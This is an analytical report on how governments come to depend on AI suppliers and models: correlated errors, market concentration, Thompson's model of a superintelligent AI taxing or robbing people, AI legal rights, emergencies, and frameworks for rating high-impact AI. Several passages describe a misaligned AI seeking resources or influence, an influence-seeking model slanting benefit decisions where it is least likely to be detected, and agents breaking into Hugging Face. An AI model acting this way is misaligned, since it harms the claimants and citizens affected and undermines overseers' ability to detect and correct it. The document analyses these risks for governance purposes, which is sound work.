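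Better models seem to have more errors in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. In forecasting, Spiro found in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

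These studies used older models and questions with known answers. Recognising an unlawful order is a different task, and a developer could train a model carefully for it. But to match five independent offices, the shared model would have to wrongly approve no more than one unlawful order in 100,000. A secret loyalty would be worse than any of these correlations, because it would affect every office using the model in the cases that mattered to whoever planted it.

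*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that the usual objections to making all decisions in a field with one algorithm fail or are not decisive. It accepts that a variety of algorithms gives better information if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. This condition matters when offices decide separate cases, because a single model that is clearly better than the alternatives will then make fewer mistakes overall, and insisting on variety would hurt claimants. In a chain of approvals, however, each office is there to catch the others' mistakes, and a somewhat better shared model is a poor substitute for those checks.

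The paper also questions whether sharing an algorithm makes one person more likely to be turned down everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) if employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since careful human recruiters would also agree about weak applicants. But a claimant gains little from consulting an agency, an appeals office and a charity's advice tool if all three give the same wrong answer.

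Offices can choose models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, since answers with more structure in common compress better. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups, a useful reduction that still leaves most of the errors.

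A person who decides before seeing any model's draft probably adds more independence than another model would. Spiro found no clear sign that AI errors had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. But these forecasters were unusually skilled, and the study could easily have missed a small effect.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Buying from several companies gives an institution a second kind of protection, an alternative if one supplier raises its price or threatens to withdraw. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

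H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H), which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by H gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

| Market | Largest shares | Herfindahl index |
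|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,350 |
| Business spending on language models, late 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |
| AI chips, 2026 | Nvidia 60% or 90%, depending on the measure | At least 3,600 or 8,100 |

The cloud figures are Synergy Research Group's estimates, reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). By these estimates, the market is about as concentrated as one with seven equal firms. It was slightly more concentrated a year earlier, when Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon at 29 per cent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13.

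The figures for models come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They are a year old and may have changed a lot, since Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share had fallen from 50 to 27 per cent in two years. If the estimates are right, the market is highly concentrated, but customers can still switch suppliers easily.

The two estimates of Nvidia's share probably measure different things. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives Nvidia over 60 per cent of the computing power of all AI chips, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 90 per cent. Part of the gap may come from chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres and never sell. Even the lower figure puts the market far above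 the threshold.

Nvidia's prices suggest that many buyers lack a good alternative. Huxiu reports that a high-end chip costs about $30,000 and that Nvidia's profit margin is 75 per cent. Its largest customers are developing alternatives. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to others, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly in chips it designed itself. In China, domestic suppliers now have more than half the market, although Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

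Concentration in one market can undo competition in another. For example, an agency might choose between three model companies that all rent computers from the same cloud provider. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The index also doesn't measure how easily a customer can switch suppliers. The benefits agency could have seven equal suppliers to choose from and still be unable to leave its current one, because the staff who would run the changeover have gone. Having many suppliers also doesn't guarantee many independent opinions, since Kohli's judges came from seven model families but were worth only about two independent votes.

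### Open-weight models and second suppliers

An open-weight model's developer has published the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The developer can't withdraw a copy that an agency already has, or change it without the agency's knowledge. An independent auditor can inspect the model without asking the developer.

An open-weight model can lower the price of a commercial one even if the agency never installs it. Suppose the open model would be worth 70 a year to the agency, compared with 100 for the vendor's system. Under Nash's rule, the vendor then gets 15, down from 40 when the agency's best alternative was worth 20. This works only if the agency still has the people and computers to run the open model. Open weights also carry risks, because users can strip out a model's safeguards and a published model could contain a hidden disposition. Products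 built on the same open model would also share some of its errors. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers almost 8 percentage points more often.

An agency could also send a fifth of its cases to a second supplier. It would pay more per case, but the second supplier would already know the files and the rules if the first one became unreasonable. Sending some cases to both would reveal a slant that only one system had.

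Competition weakens a supplier's leverage, whatever the supplier uses it for. The Pentagon, for example, could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic would not drop its terms. If a government wants help with something unlawful, and each of five suppliers would independently refuse with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one agrees is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Adding a supplier therefore makes abuse easier, whereas adding an office to a chain of approvals makes it harder because every office must agree.

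Wide access and low prices can also speed up delegation. An agency that would gain 30 a year by using an AI system instead of its own staff won't pay 40 for it, but will pay 7.5. As prices fall, more agencies buy a system and more let trained staff go. Each agency may have little to fear from its supplier, yet people as a whole become easier to do without, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want frontier AI to remain available to many parties, within and across countries, to avoid a dangerous concentration of power. They are probably right about that danger. But their proposal addresses who holds the leverage, and does little about influence that passes to AI systems without anyone seeking it. Governments could reduce both risks by keeping the market open while requiring each agency to keep some staff who decide cases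 without AI.

### Thompson's model of theft and trade

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what would restrain an AI system much stronger than any government. Thompson assumes that the system doesn't value human welfare and wants resources that people own, such as zinc for making paperclips, which it can buy or steal. Thompson then weakens people's position in the scenario step by step.

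| People's position | What the AI does | When |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish it | Trades | If punishing it costs them less than the theft does |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI | Takes a little, so that they stay | If it is patient enough |
| They can't punish it or leave | Takes part of what they make, like a tax | If it is patient enough |
| They can't punish it or leave, and it has only one chance to take | Pays in advance for goods they have not yet made | If it values later goods enough |

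The second and third cases rest on the same calculation. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, and T what it gets each period by taking a moderate share. After a complete theft, people flee or stop producing a surplus, and the AI gets only s in each later period. Let δ be the value it places on the next period's income relative to this period's. Moderation pays if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

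which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s). This has the same form as the condition for two sellers to keep their prices high. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, then δ must be at least 0.5. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory steals less from it than one who is passing through.

In the last case, people protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal. The AI can ignore them and get I, or pay now for goods worth E that arrive later. The AI pays if β, the value it places on later goods relative to present ones, is at least I/E. The worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, therefore happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

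The argument depends above all on human output remaining valuable. Thompson bases this on comparative advantage, which implies that even an AI that is better than people at everything should leave the zinc to them, because its computing power has more valuable uses. But people also use land and energy. Suppose the AI could take these and use them to run its own machines, earning 7 a period. Then s is 7 rather than 2, and δ would have to be at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 7), or 1.33, which is impossible because δ is less than 1. Once s is greater than T, people aren't protected however patient the AI is, and a patient AI gains more from replacing them than an impatient one does. Comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides while people are there, but it doesn't guarantee that their work is worth as much as the resources that keep them alive.

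Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal and that people might pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But people would have nothing to offer that it wanted and couldn't take.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But its hold on power may be much less secure than its survival. An AI that values next year's income at 99 per cent of this year's, but has only a 40 per cent chance of still being in charge next year, acts as if its discount factor, δ, were about 0.4. That is too low for moderation in the original example. Competition could therefore give people another AI to turn to but also make each AI greedier if rivals often displace one another.

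Thompson also warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, because a powerful short-sighted system would take everything immediately. The usual argument for short-term aims still holds for weaker systems, since a model that cares only about its current task has little reason to build up influence.

Leaving is harder in practice than in the model. Claimants can't take their case to another country's benefits agency, and moving to a rival AI helps people only if it treats them better than the one they left. Pricing agents that valued future profits highly kept prices high without communicating, and AI systems that compete for people might similarly avoid competing to offer better treatment.

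Punishment becomes less credible as dependence grows. If an agency loses 30 a year to a vendor's slant but would lose 80 by switching the system off, it will tolerate the slant. States have strong means of punishing AI companies. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list antitrust cases, fines, and restrictions on electricity and computing power, but note that companies can respond by threatening to relocate. A company can move its headquarters more easily than its data centres, so a state may still be able to restrict the company's electricity after losing the ability to tax it.

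Thompson also treats humanity as one player. In practice, the people who would have to give something up to punish an AI are often not the ones it harmed, and some people would profit by siding with it. Withholding output would require millions of people to accept a bare living while any of them could do better by secretly producing more. Even a single producer might cheat, because work has a cost that the model leaves out. A producer paid in advance might prefer to keep the payment and produce nothing, and an AI that expected this would not pay.

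The model shows that strength and bad aims don't by themselves lead to the worst outcome. But Thompson's standard for avoiding catastrophe is low. Life under an autocrat who takes as much as people will bear meets it, and Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to a slave-owner. Most of the outcomes in the table would count as disempowerment.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

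*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that current law gives a capable, misaligned AI system good reason to strike first, because it lets people switch the system off or retrain it whenever they like. People know this, so they also have reason to strike first. To change these incentives, Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, but not the right to vote.

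Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Striking is better whatever the other side does, so both strike and get 1. If trade raises the value of peace to 5, neither side gains by striking a peaceful partner. But each would still strike if it expected the other to, so the rights help only if both sides believe the courts will uphold them.

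That belief may be hard to create. A legislature can repeal a right, and a developer could retrain a system to seek less. It is also unclear who holds a contract when a model runs as thousands of copies and its developer replaces it within months. Salib and Goldstein's argument, like Thompson's, depends on people having something worth buying. An influence-seeking system could also use the income and property to entrench itself.

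The proposal makes most sense for systems that people can no longer reliably retrain but that still depend on people. It is uncertain whether systems will ever be in that position, or for how long. For current systems, which developers can retrain at will, the main effect would probably be to let companies shift blame onto software.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to adopt AI slowly, and they think institutions can remain in control after adopting it. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. It recommends methods engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and limiting each program to the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies lose money when they lose control of their systems, and that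 regulators can deal with industries where this incentive is too weak. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

They also oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands, because a society with a few guarded systems has a few points at which everything can fail. This position fits the evidence on correlated errors and is a reasonable default for an office that can still choose how to use AI.

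Events have gone against some of their expectations. They doubted that AI would be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI systems have since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, although that is not quite the same as getting people to act against their interests. Limits on access also failed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tieman and Markou cite the break-in as an example of near-identical agents failing together, with few refusing to take part.

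Limits on an AI system are harder to impose when the authority responsible for them depends on that system. A regulator can order a bank to keep people in charge of lending because the regulator doesn't need the bank's software, but a ministry that can't clear its own backlog without an AI system is badly placed to restrict it.

### Emergencies, speed and secrecy

Emergencies can change who holds a veto. Congress normally has to agree before a US president gets new powers, but it can need a supermajority to take emergency powers back. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both houses. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made that method unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the measure and the House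 fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

A crisis also weakens competition between suppliers. By the end of July 2020 the British government had awarded £18 billion of pandemic contracts, £10.5 billion of it without competition, according to the National Audit Office. An agency that must pay claims this month can't use a rival supplier that needs a year to set up. The agency's outside option is then worth almost nothing, so a vendor could demand half the value of the service or a contract that outlasts the crisis.

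Rapid technological change does similar damage without any declaration. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technological change happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People and institutions would not speed up with the technology, so it would be like living through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

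South Korea's lawmakers had just enough time to vote down martial law in December 2024. President Yoon declared it at about 10.30 in the evening, and by about one in the morning 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing fences. Automated systems that could lock the building, freeze accounts and cut communications within minutes might have done all of this before the vote. AI could also have helped the lawmakers, for instance by warning them sooner, but they would still have had to reach the chamber.

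Secrecy weakens the remaining checks because people can't veto, leave or punish what they don't know about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance programme because they couldn't show that it would affect them. They couldn't show this mainly because the programme was secret. If an agency used a classified model to choose whom to investigate, its choices would be similarly hard to challenge. Outside researchers also couldn't test whether the classified model made the same errors as the model that reviewed its decisions.

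Governments sometimes need to act fast and in secret, so a time limit on emergency use of AI is more practical than a ban. South Africa's constitution ends a state of emergency after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority and every later one needs 60 per cent, so the power gets harder to keep. A law could set similar limits on emergency contracts for AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, which let a minister extend it month by month for just over two years without a vote in parliament.

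## How influence can be rated as high-impact

Time limits, second suppliers and staff who decide cases without AI all cost money, so a government has to choose where to require them. Rating how serious each system's influence is would help it choose. Governments and AI companies already sort AI into classes such as "high-impact" and "high-risk", but they use different criteria, so a system in the top class on one scale may not fall into any class on another.

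### What a rating has to capture

Influence can be rated by its reach, which is the number of people and institutions it affects, and its depth, which is how far it changes what they would otherwise decide. A chatbot that moves ten million voters by a hundredth of a point has great reach but hardly any depth, and the reverse is true of a drafting tool that one judge always follows. A rater also needs to know whether anyone can notice and contest the change, how long it would take to reverse, and how likely it is to happen.

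The EU's AI Act has one of the fuller lists of criteria for rating impact. Before the European Commission adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, it must consider how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect, according to the text of Article 7 on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. It must also consider whether people can realistically opt out, how much more power the organisation using the system has than they do, and how reversible the outcome is. For a system that handles benefit claims, these criteria cover the claimant's dependence on the benefit but not the agency's dependence on its supplier, which largely determines how hard the system would be to remove.

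Canadian federal departments that automate decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which scores systems on 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and sorts them into four levels. The questions cover how long a decision's effects last and whether the department can reverse it. But the section on impact is worth only 52 points and the one on the type of decision 8, while the section on data is worth 55. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision type, and no points elsewhere, would get 36 per cent, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so a department that hasn't checked how long the effects of a wrongful refusal last can get a lower rating than one that has.

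### Likelihood times severity

In the AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Many raters multiply the two, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. This works well enough for separate accidents whose damage people can repair.

Suppose a government has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control over some area of policy. If it always regains control after a year, it can expect to spend about half a year without control over the next 50 years. If it never regains control, it can expect to spend about 11 years without it, because a loss in year 5 still counts in year 50. The yearly likelihood and the harm per year are the same in both cases. A rater could account for the difference by including duration in the severity before multiplying it by the likelihood, but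 would have to know how long the loss would last, which is often the hardest part to estimate.

A different problem is that rating decisions one at a time can miss harm that accumulates. Suppose a government with 50 agencies can replace its AI supplier as long as ten of them still have staff who can decide cases without AI. The government keeps this ability after the first 40 agencies let those staff go, so a rater who looked at each agency separately could give each a severity of zero. When the 41st agency does the same, the whole government loses the ability to replace its supplier.

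Many organisations rate risks by multiplying likelihood and severity scores from 1 to 5 instead of real quantities. A likelihood of 4 and a severity of 2 then give the same result as a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4, even if a severity of 4 stands for a harm a thousand times worse. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

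Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying a system's capability, autonomy, access and other properties together to get one universal measure of risk. They point out that people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. The vendor's slanted model at the benefits agency, which only writes drafts, is an example.

Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that irreversible harm also deserves separate treatment because nobody can learn from it and do better next time. They reproduce a grid by Nick Bostrom that rates a harm's scope, from one person to nearly all future generations, separately from its severity, from barely noticeable to crushing. A slow transfer of decisions to AI could begin with an unusual combination of wide scope and low severity, affecting many generations while each one barely notices.

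### The federal test in the United States

American federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It classes a use of AI as high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that using AI to make decisions on benefits is high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, and give people access to human review.

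A use of AI can be high-impact even if an official signs off on the output. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, applied the test to recruitment for the federal personnel office and called it "functional, not formal". If officials approve a system's output without independently reviewing the record, agencies must treat the use as high-impact. This is close to a test of who has real authority. A tool can therefore become high-impact without any change to the software, because officials get busier and stop reading the files. However, the agency would have to notice this itself, and it has little reason to look.

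The memorandum has other gaps. It doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, and under certain conditions it exempts small, short pilots from the minimum safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual safeguards. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the list of high-impact uses omits some uses related to election infrastructure that an earlier memorandum had included.

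Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems, or about one in eight. Agencies declared another 110 not high-impact, although they fell into a category presumed to be high-impact. Some of those judgements may be right, but FedScoop found substantial variation in what agencies disclose as high-impact. Classifying a system as high-impact also doesn't guarantee that the required safeguards are in place. Before the April 2026 deadline for those safeguards, MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

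OMB advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in to one vendor, but an agency's dependence on a vendor does not affect whether a use counts as high-impact. Fifty agencies could each complete a satisfactory assessment of the same model without anyone assessing the consequences of all fifty relying on it.

### European rules for uses and models

*Annex III* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, helping judges interpret and apply the law, and influencing elections or how people vote. The election category covers only systems intended to influence voting, so it would probably not cover a general chatbot that misleads voters by accident. It also excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising a campaign. The list does not include choosing between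 bidders for public contracts, the job Albania's prime minister promised the AI system Diella would do.

According to the text of Article 6 from Mishcon de Reya, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. An agency might try to use this exemption by splitting a drafting system into separate tools for extracting the facts, finding similar cases and suggesting wording. In its guidance on courts, the European Commission rejects this approach and assesses such tools together, because their combined output may influence the judgment.

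Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission is also still deciding what belongs on the list. In May it released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation.

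The Act rates general-purpose models separately. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and that the Act presumes this if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model below this threshold could still draft every benefits decision in a country. The Commission can also designate a model because of its reach, which the Act presumes when the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model built only for government agencies might have no business users.

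The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. It names four risks they must always assess, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It is unclear whether this covers an agency that could shut down its model but depends on it too much to do so. Harmful manipulation includes the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. The code also lists concentration of power among the further risks developers should consider. A developer could assess gradual dependence on a model as part of that risk, but doesn't have to treat it as a separate category.

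### Deaths, dollars and company thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Such a threshold can miss harm that builds up through many smaller actions. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion, well over a billion US dollars, through separate demands for payment sent over years. Even if a modern AI model had sent them, the total would not have come from a single incident.

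Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. The threshold mainly tests persuasive skill, so a system could gain great influence over an agency without approaching it, for example if officials signed its drafts without reading them. The framework has a separate threshold for models that might use reasoning to get around human control, which is more relevant to an influence-seeking system.

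OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but removed it from the tracked categories in April 2025. The company said it would handle persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The 2025 framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. To qualify for tracking, a harm must also be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A permanent loss of control over government could meet that condition, but the framework also requires that a harm be measurable in advance, which would be hard in this case.

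In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might autonomously do things that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk very low but not completely negligible. In November 2026 it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, Help Net Security reported. Counting contributions to a later catastrophe is useful here because a model that quietly made itself indispensable might do no serious harm for years. But the ratings concern what a model does against its developer's wishes, so they wouldn't cover a vendor that deliberately slanted the model or officials who stopped reading material for themselves.

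| Scale | What it rates | Slow transfer of decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance | Each use by an agency | Registers the uses one at a time, but not their total |
| EU list of high-risk uses | Each listed use | Registers benefits and court decisions, but misses procurement |
| EU "high-impact capabilities" | A model's ability or reach | Misses a weaker model used throughout a government |
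| EU code of practice | Risks from the most capable models | Could register it, depending on how the developer reads the code |
| Canada's impact assessment | Each automated decision system | Registers each system, including how reversible its decisions are |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and property losses in one incident | Misses it |
| Google DeepMind on manipulation | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour | Misses it unless persuasion is the cause |
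| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm in tracked categories | Mostly misses it |
| Anthropic's risk ratings | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Registers an influence-seeking model only |

### Counting votes

Political scientists have a way to measure power when people vote. In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), the lawyer John Banzhaf counted how often each member of a voting body can turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving it. If member i can do this in ηᵢ coalitions, that member's share of the power is

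βᵢ = ηᵢ/(η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + …)

Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two members can pass it. Each pair would lose if either member left, while the coalition of all three would still win without any one of them. Each member is therefore critical in two coalitions, so each holds a third of the power, even though one has only 2 votes. If a proposal needed 52 votes, the smallest member would have no power and the other two would have half each.

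Banzhaf was interested in real bodies such as the board of Nassau County, New York. In 1964 its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and they needed 58 to pass anything. Any two of the three members with the most votes could reach 58, and no coalition could reach it without two of them. The member with 21 votes therefore had no power, just like the members with 2.

The index could describe the power of an AI system with a vote, such as SKAI on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. But it assigns zero power to a system without a vote, however much the voters rely on it. At the benefits agency, the official has the only vote, so the official's index is 1 and the drafting system's is 0, even though an audit with opposite drafts gave the system an M of 0.8.

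It also misses the power to set the agenda. Suppose three people with one vote each must choose between options X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. In pairwise votes, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. A system that schedules the votes and favours X can put Y against Z first, then the winner, Y, against X. It could make any of the three win by changing the order, provided that the members vote honestly at each stage. If their preferences didn't form such a cycle, the system would have less freedom, unless it could also leave options off the list.

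Banzhaf's method gives every combination of votes equal weight, as if each member tossed a coin. That assumption fails when members take the same advice. If the members with 49 and 2 votes both followed one model, they would together control 51 votes, and the other member could never affect the result. The index based on their formal votes would still give each of the three members a third of the voting power.

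### Rating the benefits agency

A simple scale can show how much a rating depends on the size of the deployment and on the judgements behind it.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One institution | Several institutions | Most of a government or economy |
| Depth (share of their decisions changed) | Under 1% | 1% to 10% | Over 10% |
| Time to reverse | Under a year | One to ten years | No realistic way back |

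On this scale, influence is high-impact if both its reach and its depth are in class 3, or if it can't realistically be reversed. Influence that is harder to notice and contest takes longer to reverse, since a slant lasts at least until somebody finds it. The impact rating doesn't include likelihood.

Suppose the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and the system wrongly drafts refusals for 5 per cent of them. With an M of 0.8, officials refuse an extra 4,000 claims, or 4 per cent of the total. The influence is in class 1 for reach and class 2 for depth. It is also in class 2 for time to reverse, because the agency would need a few years to rebuild its staff. These ratings are the same whether the model is seeking influence, the vendor has tuned it to refuse claims, or it has misread a form. All three cases are serious for the claimants, but none is high-impact.

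Suppose 50 agencies of this size use the same vendor. The vendor's slant towards saving money could affect decisions at all of them and cause 200,000 wrong decisions a year. An error in reading a medical form affects only the agencies that handle that form, so if five of them do, it causes 20,000 wrong decisions a year.

An influence-seeking model could also bias decisions at all 50 agencies, but not always in the same direction. It favours refusals at the benefits agency, where claimants seldom complain, but might favour approvals at a licensing agency, where refused businesses could hire lawyers. An auditor who looked for a government-wide bias towards refusals would therefore find the vendor's bias more easily than the model's.

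| Version, with one supplier for 50 agencies | Reach | Depth now | Depth possible | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model seeks influence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The vendor slants the model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The model misreads a form | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 |

None of these versions would yet be extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, because 200,000 wrong decisions a year don't severely disempower a majority of people. The misread form could never qualify, however much harm it did, because their definition requires an actor or small group to acquire power. Sienicki and Sienicki define a different top class, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses both meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to restore it. This could happen without anyone gaining power. They stress that delegation alone doesn't show that this has happened,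 because people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

### Where careful raters could differ

Two raters who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about depth. One might count the 4 per cent of decisions that the vendor's slant changes today. The other might point out that with an M of 0.8, the vendor could change far more whenever it liked, which puts the influence in class 3 and makes it high-impact. Possible depth seems the better measure here because a vendor's power includes what it has not yet used, though officials would probably become suspicious well before the depth reached 80 per cent. For a misread form, present depth is the better guide because nobody can increase it. An influence-seeking model is harder to rate because nobody knows how far it would go.

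Raters might also disagree about what to count as one influence. A rater who looks at the misread form finds an error in five agencies, while one who looks at the habit of signing drafts unread finds that habit in all 50, each with its own undiscovered errors, and puts the reach in class 3. An agency's managers would probably prefer to rate one error at a time, because they can fix it and close the file.

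How long a reversal would take depends on how many trained staff remain. Suppose the government needs 5,000 people who can decide cases unaided, and each can train two more a year, so their number triples annually. The government would need just over four years if it started with 50 such people, and just over six if it started with five. If nobody were left, it would have to rely on retired officials and old files, and a rater could reasonably conclude that there was no realistic way back. All three versions would then be high-impact, including the misread form. A rater would therefore learn more by counting the remaining staff than by testing the model again.

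Raters have the least evidence about likelihood. Unintended errors persisted for years in Michigan's and Australia's benefits systems. A vendor has a clear motive to slant a model, but would risk prosecution and the loss of its contracts. For an influence-seeking model, one rater might estimate a probability of 1 per cent and another 10 per cent, and no existing test could settle which was closer. If they multiplied likelihood by severity, their results would differ tenfold even if they agreed on severity.
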